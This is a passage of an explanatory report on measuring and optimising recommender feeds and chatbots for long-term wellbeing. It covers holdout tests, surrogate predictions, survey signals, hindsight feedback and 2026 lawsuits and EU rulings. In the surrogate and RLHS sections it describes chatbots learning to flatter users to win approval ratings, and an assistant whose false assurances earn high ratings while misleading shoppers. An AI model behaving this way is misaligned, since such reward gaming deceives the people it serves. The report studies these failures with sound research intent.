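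To get results before the experiment ended, the team also gave the new version to a fresh random group each day and compared that group with people who had been using it for months. These studies led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business.

Reversals like these are uncommon. Most workshop participants didn't consider them a widespread problem, and suspected that published work overstates how common they are because reversals are interesting. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have been the same as the decision after two months.

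This is a fair defence of short tests for most product changes, but a weaker one for the changes that matter here. Participants said reversals were more common when a company changed its signals of content quality, which is a form of reweighting. At Netflix, "long-term" meant only two months. Nearly all of these comparisons measured engagement, so they show that early engagement usually predicts later engagement, but not whether either predicts wellbeing.

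In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Ravi Iyer gave a practical reason why companies favour quick results. Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, said it's hard to persuade a team to accept something that damages its current metrics for the sake of a possible benefit in two years.

### Holdouts of a year or more

In an expert report published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms run long holdouts, in which a new group of users each year keeps the same version of the product for at least 12 months. The platform would compare this group with everyone else on three kinds of measure: how many people still use the product daily after one, six and twelve months, what people say about their experience in surveys or interviews, and broader benefits or harms such as changes in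 wellbeing.

Under the proposal, the holdout would resemble the whole user base in age, region and level of use, with extra people from groups at higher risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users. An outside auditor would inspect both versions of the product every year, because the comparison is easy to distort. For instance, if a platform stopped retraining the holdout's prediction models, the holdout's feed would get steadily worse and the updated product would look good by comparison.

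However, a yearly holdout compares the old product with one that includes hundreds of changes. If wellbeing is 0.03 standard deviations lower with the updated product, nobody can tell whether the cause was a new weight on replies, a redesigned video player or more advertisements. To measure the effect of one weight, a company would have to keep a separate group on the old value while giving that group every other update. The yearly holdout is better for checking whether a platform as a whole is getting better or worse for people.

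Facebook already has a nine-year holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who were shown no advertisements. Collis says in a talk, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, that the researchers "stumbled upon" this group. Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, reports that they used real payments to find out how much 53,083 users would accept to deactivate their accounts. The amount did not differ significantly between users who saw advertisements and users who didn't.

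The price someone puts on Facebook doesn't measure their mood, and as the TikTok experiment showed, it can include the fear of being left out. A sample of current users also omits anyone who quit because of the advertisements. But the study shows that a company could, with little extra work, learn more from the holdouts it already runs. It has already randomised the users and waited, so it only has to survey them about their wellbeing.

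### Predicting a year from a few weeks

Companies don't want to wait a year to evaluate each change, so they look for early measures that predict the later outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several early measures into one prediction. They tested the method on a job-training programme in California and found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years.

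A company could use the method for wellbeing in three steps:

1. Take past data on users whose wellbeing it measured a year later, and fit a formula that predicts this from early measures such as satisfaction, regret and late-night use.
2. Run a short A/B test of the new weights and apply the formula to each user in both groups.
3. Treat the difference between the two average predictions as the estimated effect after a year.

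*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this estimate. The short test must be properly randomised. The early measures must capture the whole effect of the change on the later outcome (surrogacy). The relationship between the early measures and the later outcome must be the same in the past data as in the new test (comparability).

Surrogacy fails if the new weights affect wellbeing through something the early measures don't capture. Suppose the formula predicts that each standard deviation of early satisfaction adds half a standard deviation of wellbeing a year later. New weights raise satisfaction by 0.10, so the company predicts a gain of 0.05. But they also show people fewer posts from close friends, and the reduced contact lowers wellbeing by 0.12 over the year. The true effect is a loss of 0.07. Running the short test on more people would only make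 the company more confident in its wrong prediction.

A ranking change is especially likely to break this assumption because it continues after the test. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that earlier methods mostly dealt with short treatments, such as a training course. A new weight affects users for as long as it stays in the formula, so two weeks of data can't show all its effects.

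Comparability fails when a company starts optimising an early measure. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the platform notices this and sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will be active on day 7, but without the reasons that used to keep people coming back. Thumbs-up ratings could fail in the same way. In past data, users might give them mostly for helpful replies, so the ratings predict later benefit. After training on those ratings, a chatbot might get many of them by flattering users, and predictions based on the past data would then overestimate the later benefit.

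Past data can also mislead because the same people tend to do well on both measures. Someone with plenty of free time will probably use a platform a lot this week and next year, even if this week's use has no effect on next year's. Workshop participants therefore preferred to learn the formula from long past experiments. This takes at least as many long experiments as there are early measures in the formula, and few companies have enough. Teams also tend to stop a test when its early results are very bad, so they have fewer long-run examples of harm to learn from.

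*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that short tests at Netflix predict long-run results accurately enough that their speed outweighs the lost reliability. That conclusion depends on having long-run results to check the predictions against. A company that has never measured users' wellbeing after a year can't know whether its predictions are accurate, so it needs at least a few long experiments before it can rely on short ones.

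### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to reduce late-night use of a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos telling viewers it was time to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform gave these videos a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed.

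The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, and total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender data on what some users liked. The recommender had rarely offered these users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they would watch them. After they watched the reminders, it gave a larger share of their feeds to entertainment (games, anime, sports and celebrity videos) and a smaller share to books, cars and current affairs. These shifts lasted after the bonus ended.

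Two other comparisons support this explanation. Use didn't change among people who never opened the app at night, and neither did the time people spent watching live streams, which a separate system recommends. Still, the researchers used what the recommender showed people to infer what it had learned, and they can't rule out that the celebrities made users fonder of the platform.

The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. The bonus caused only about 16% of the group to see a reminder they would otherwise have missed. If those people account for the whole effect, their late-night use rose by 93%, which is a lot to attribute to a video less than thirty seconds long. The study measured use rather than sleep or mood, and the researchers leave open the effect on users' welfare.

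The experiment nevertheless shows how a test of changes to a feed can mislead, because a company that counted only how many people watched the reminders would have called the campaign a success. New weights change what people do, and the recommender then learns from that behaviour, so a test has to run long enough to include the retraining. The same problem complicates Google's method of giving both groups the same version at the end. Any remaining difference between the groups could come from a change in the people or from the profiles the recommender has built of them. A company could separate the two by resetting the profiles in a random half of each group.

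### When one user's version affects another

An ordinary A/B test assumes that one person's version doesn't affect anyone in the other group. Platforms break this assumption when they train one recommender on everyone's behaviour. In the bedtime experiment, training on data from people who saw the reminders could have changed the control group's feeds too, making the measured effect too small. Luo and colleagues expect this spillover to be limited, because only 10% of users had the bonus and most personalisation depends on a user's own history.

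During a test of new weights on 1% of users, the recommender still learns almost entirely from people with the old weights. After the launch, all of its new data come from people with the new weights, so the feed may change in ways the test did not show.

People also affect each other. A teenager whose feed becomes less compelling may still spend the evening on it because her friends do, so testing the change on her alone could miss most of its benefit. A company can avoid this by randomising whole towns or schools instead of individuals. This requires a larger sample, because people in the same place tend to resemble each other. With 1,000 participants in each town, and 1% of the variation in wellbeing lying between towns, the number of people needed per group to detect a difference of 0.05 rises from 6,300 to about 69,000, spread over 69 towns.

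Even that wouldn't show how people who publish to the whole country adapt, a gap that Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests. A platform could measure this adaptation by introducing the new weights in one country or language at a time and comparing the places that have them with those that don't yet. This comparison would have far fewer units, so the evidence would be weaker.

Chatbot users have fewer links to one another, but a chatbot may still harm people outside the test. For example, if a flattering chatbot persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, a survey of the chatbot's users will record his mood but not hers.

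### Consent to a suspected harm

The best argument for testing suspect weights on people is that launching them without a test is often worse, because it exposes everyone to the same risk and the company learns less. But this doesn't justify a test when the company already has good reason to expect harm, because it could drop the weights instead. A test is easiest to defend when informed people disagree about whether the weights would hurt anyone.

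The company can often design the test to lower the risk. If it suspects an existing weight does harm, it can reduce that weight for a random group and leave it unchanged for everyone else. Nobody then faces more risk than before, and the comparison still measures the weight's effect. This is probably the only acceptable design for people in a mental health crisis.

Consent practices vary. In the 2020 Facebook trial, people agreed to deactivate their accounts for money, and Nieman Lab notes that anyone who tried to log back in was warned that they would lose the payment. By contrast, Moehring and colleagues say that most people in a holdout never find out they are in one, even though their version of the product can differ greatly from everyone else's.

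Asking for consent can bias a trial's results. Few of the people invited to the 2020 trial took part, and participants who know what has changed may report the effect they expect. A reasonable compromise is to invite people to join a research panel and explain that they may get different versions of the product, some of which could be worse for them. They could leave at any time, but the company wouldn't tell them which version they had until the end, so people on every version would have the same expectations. People who join the panel will still differ from those who refuse, so the company should report how panel members compare with other users in age and use of the product.

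The company shouldn't decide alone when to stop a test, because it may profit from a change that raises engagement but hurts some users. In medical trials, an independent committee often makes this decision, reviewing the results for each group as they come in. A similar committee could apply the stopping rules for a test of new weights.

Long holdouts can also deprive users of an improvement. Facebook gathered evidence that its quality signals were good for long-term use by withholding some of them from a random group for two years, and those people presumably saw more clickbait as a result. To limit this problem, Moehring and colleagues would let platforms give the holdout group any change designed to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as one that reduces suicidal thoughts, provided that it doesn't also increase engagement or revenue.

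## Other targets for optimisation, and their costs

If a company finds that giving weight to clicks or thumbs-ups is hurting people, it needs another signal to rank its feed or train its chatbot. The alternatives are also proxies, and people or models can learn to game them.

### From clicks to watch time to survey answers

In 2012 YouTube moved from maximising clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that clicks fell at first but more users stayed in the long run. Viewers click before they see the video, so ranking by clicks favours a misleading title as much as an honest one. Ranking by watch time puts misleading titles at a disadvantage, but it favours anything that keeps people watching, whether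 or not they are glad they watched.

YouTube therefore added surveys. It asks some viewers what they thought of a video and adds everyone else's predicted answers to the ranking score:

score = … + w(survey) × P(good answer)

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. One advantage of these surveys is that the platform picks at random whom to ask, whereas engagement data over-represents the small share of users who produce most clicks and comments.

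However, platforms get few survey answers, and their predictions of those answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers. If both follow a bell curve, the post with the best prediction out of a thousand will get an answer about 0.65 standard deviations above average. With perfect predictions, it would be 3.2 standard deviations above. A model this weak can still improve a feed, but it achieves only a fifth of the possible gain.

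The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found that users answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Many mediocre posts qualify as "worth your time". A company can also try different questions until one supports a decision it has already made. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible choice, but it makes the survey weaker as independent evidence of what users want. Creators could also game the prediction model, for example by adding an inspiring caption to a worthless video if such captions usually earn good answers.

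In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used users' predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' finding that sorting tweets by stated preference produced a calmer feed. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

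The evidence on wellbeing is less encouraging. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably have detected a difference as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. An Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but didn't affect general wellbeing. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to make people happier in general. YouTube researchers also chose a narrow target when they adjusted a recommender to cut "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it.

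### Quality scores and buttons

A quality score, which can come from paid raters, a classifier or a fixed rule, rates an item regardless of who will see it. Some platforms also give credit to posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, a method called bridging-based ranking. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be more respectful and helpful. People could game a bridging score by using fake accounts to pose as the other side. Bridging is meant to improve public conversation, and the feed built on it in the trial by Stray and colleagues did not measurably improve wellbeing.

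A platform can also remove a signal's weight for certain topics. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop had also modified their rankings of political and health content. Iyer told Hendrix that publishers used to tell Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. This is a reason to expect that changing the ranking for everyone would have benefits that a test on a few users would miss.

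Buttons for hiding a post give a clearer signal than a comment. Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from this kind of feedback and added it to the ranking. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10% less common. But groups sometimes hide or report their opponents' posts to bury them. Platforms respond by capping the influence of these signals or by giving users trust scores.

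### Asking after the outcome is known

Users usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested giving the rater this knowledge during training. They trained small Llama models as shopping assistants that could see product features hidden from the shopper. A larger language model played the shopper, asked questions and chose one of three products or none. In ordinary training, it then compared two conversations and picked the better one. In the hindsight version, it was first told how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the television met the shopper's requirement for 8K resolution.

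Suppose the right television is worth +1 to the shopper and the wrong one −1. If the shopper believes with probability p that a television is right, its expected value at the end of the chat is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Say the true chance is 0.3, but the assistant's false assurance raises the shopper's estimate, p, to 0.9. The shopper then expects 0.8 and rates the chat highly. A simulator that doesn't see the conversation will still produce the right television 30% of the time, so the average result is −0.4. Buying nothing is worth 0, so honest advice scores higher. Even if the simulator has the wrong odds, the assistant can't improve them by sounding confident, though the assistant may still learn bad advice from the simulator's mistakes.

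Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people a shopping task, half with an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on hindsight. A choice scored −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with a lower score if a cheaper one would also have been suitable.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
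| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the item | 64% | 23% |

A rating taken at the end of the chat would have slightly favoured the assistant that misled people. The same kind of language model supplied both sorts of training feedback, so the improvement came from the information the judge was given, and replacing human raters with a model would not have been enough on its own.

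Shopping is an easy case, because the researchers set each person's requirements and could look up whether the product met them. There is no such way to check how a user's sister would react to an apology, so the chatbot would be trained on a simulator's guesses. The reward would also omit any consequences that the simulation leaves out. In the experiment with people, participants who didn't buy anything got no further information, so a chatbot trained on their ratings could avoid low ratings by talking people out of good purchases. Hindsight also doesn't protect users from a system that changes what they want, because they may approve of the result once they have changed.

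### Written principles as a counterweight

A company can also base a grading rubric on written principles for how its chatbot should behave, and include the resulting grade in the reward alongside approval. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a model's feedback to create the data for training a reward model.

In the earlier café example, with an approval weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scored 0.95 and the candid one 0.90. Suppose a grader checking for honesty gives the candid reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. If that grade is added to the score with any weight above one sixth, the candid reply scores higher. But if the chatbot learns to make flattery sound balanced, and the flattering reply's grade rises to 0.85, the weight would have to exceed 1 for the candid reply to score higher.

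Principles have an effect only if they influence training or can block a release. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited flattery when the April 2025 update went out. A principle's wording can also cause harm. For example, a rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided correcting the user. Compliance with more specific rules is easier to grade. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that when a user asks something like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer. A chatbot could follow that rule and still ask only questions that favour the answer the user hopes to hear. It could also do harm by staying neutral with someone whose boyfriend is violent.

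### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose that chatbot providers offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Ordinary training would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising. They argue that training on approval already settles three questions by default, and that this mode should settle them differently.

| Choice | Training on approval | Proposed mode |
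|---|---|---|
| Horizon | what the user endorses at the end of a reply | later regret, clarity and progress towards goals |
| Persons counted | the current user | also other people whom the advice might harm, and groups that get more or less pushback |
| Role | do as asked unless a safety rule intervenes | the user picks a concierge who does the task, a collaborator who thinks it through, or a coach who challenges |

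Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply the first time, but over several weeks such replies can delay an honest look at the relationship, a harm that ratings of single replies don't capture.

Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals that could be used instead of user feedback. The cheapest scores each reply for habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view. A more expensive option uses a model trained to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will turn out. The most expensive compares whole conversations by their later results, such as regret.

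These signals could go wrong. A chatbot could add "How might he see it?" to every reply without helping anyone. A prediction model would have the same problems as the surrogate measures described earlier, because training the chatbot changes the relationship the model learned. If the reward is progress towards goals, the chatbot might steer people towards easy ones. Nobody has yet tested the full proposal, so there is no evidence that such a mode would improve wellbeing.

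### Paternalism and disagreement about the good life

Critics could object that a chatbot should not decide what is good for an adult. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see a short reason whenever it disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Their answer meets much of the objection, and training on approval, the usual alternative, isn't neutral either, since it also favours some answers over others.

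Letting users switch the coach off also weakens the protection. Someone who chooses the coach when she is calm may turn it off later, just when she had wanted it to hold firm. A short delay before it switches off would give her earlier decision some force, but would slightly limit her freedom. Whether that is acceptable probably depends on whether she agreed to the delay.

The mode may attract few users. According to a 2021 Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when the company hid them by default. The default affects both figures, so neither on its own measures what people want. Still, an optional mode could easily miss the people who need it most, including those who grew attached to GPT-4o for its warmth.

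People also disagree about what a good life is, for example about whether a demanding career is worth missing family dinners for. A provider can avoid imposing a single answer by measuring progress towards each user's own goals. This works well when someone wants to learn Spanish, but badly when someone with an eating disorder wants to lose more weight. In the second case, the provider has to overrule the user and needs some standard for doing so.

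Considering other people's interests makes the judgement harder still. A reply that persuades a man to apologise to his sister may help her and embarrass him. Training with several objectives can represent both interests, but someone at the company must choose how much weight each gets. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for. Disclosure would let users and auditors see whose interests the company favoured, though it won't settle the disagreement over whose should be.

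### Late answers and private lives

Answers about later outcomes needn't be rarer than ratings. If a company follows up on 2% of a million conversations and one person in ten replies, it gets 2,000 answers. Meta's users leave hearts on only about 1,000 of every million messages.

Noise is a bigger problem than scarcity. A person's regret after six weeks reflects many conversations and much else in her life. If a chatbot habit correlates at 0.3 with later regret, a researcher needs about 85 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. At 0.1 that rises to about 780, and at 0.03 to about 8,700. Even if the researcher detects a correlation, it may reflect which users bring out the habit. The company would have to randomise the chatbot's behaviour to find out whether the habit causes regret.

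Privacy limits how a company can use the answers. To compare two versions of a chatbot, the company only needs to know which version each person had and how they are doing. To train on the answers, it has to link each one to a conversation that may describe a divorce or an illness. Anderson and colleagues suggest using voluntary follow-ups first for evaluation, which is less intrusive, and for training only after validation. They also want the mode to notice signs such as lost sleep, rising distress or repeated requests for reassurance. That requires closer monitoring, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a stored profile can itself make a model more agreeable. Users should be able to accept the follow-ups without the monitoring.

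### Helping people leave, and wanting them back

OpenAI says that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. In August 2025 it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Yet it also tracks return visits, and expects that people whom ChatGPT helps will come back and subscribe long term.

These positions are compatible when people come back because ChatGPT is useful. But suppose one user understands her lab results after a single visit and doesn't need ChatGPT again for two months, while another returns every evening to ask whether her boyfriend still loves her. The second user scores higher on a measure of daily returns. A company funded by subscriptions has less reason to prolong each session than one funded by advertising, but it still gains from keeping people who feel unable to leave. OpenAI could also ask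 users later whether their problem was solved, and give their answers priority over the return rate when the two conflict.

### Courts and regulators at the end of 2026

American courts have begun to hold companies responsible for addictive design. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that using Meta's platforms and Google's YouTube as a child had caused her anxiety and depression. Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta the same month. Citing Reuters, the Russian trade site Sostav reports in *Meta урегулировала второй иск о зависимости подростков от соцсетей* that the California jury found negligence and that a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health.

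In June a judge rejected Meta and Google's bid to overturn the California verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). About 9,800 other personal injury cases against the largest platforms were pending in November, and Meta had settled several. The California verdict concerns harm to one person from the platforms' design as a whole, so it can't establish the average effect of a single ranking weight.

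In the largest settlement, on 26 August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and the option of a non-personalised feed. WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the limit would fall to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap took similar steps. That condition reflects an incentive problem, because a company that limits use on its own may lose teenagers to its rivals.

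The non-personalised feed may have its own drawbacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the 2020 trials of chronological feeds, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% and 20%. An independent auditor will assess how well Meta's safety features work, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it.

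The European Union has gone further in regulating ranking itself, under its Digital Services Act. In February 2026 the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram, according to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026).

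On 6 November the European Commission said TikTok's For You feed could trap vulnerable people in repeated videos about sadness or body image. It wants TikTok to stop using watch time as a criterion and to give more weight to what users say they want. The Czech broadcaster ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports that the "not interested" button may fail because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than the user's wishes. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok can respond before any final decision, and could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

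Dropping watch time would be a drastic reweighting, and its effect would depend on what replaced it. YouTube adopted watch time partly because ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles, so a feed that relied on clicks and likes might bring them back. Explicit preferences are a better replacement in principle, but few users adjust the controls for setting them. TikTok would probably have to predict most people's preferences from surveys, and its feed would then have all the weaknesses of those predictions.

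In its findings, the Commission treats assessing risks to wellbeing as a legal duty. In February it faulted TikTok for not adequately assessing how its design could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. But a company can assess risks without running an experiment, and none of these cases has established a duty to run randomised tests that measure wellbeing. The Commission has also suggested that TikTok test its algorithm regularly, according to the Romanian channel Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*. TikTok might be able to do that by counting how many sad videos a test account receives, without asking users how they feel.
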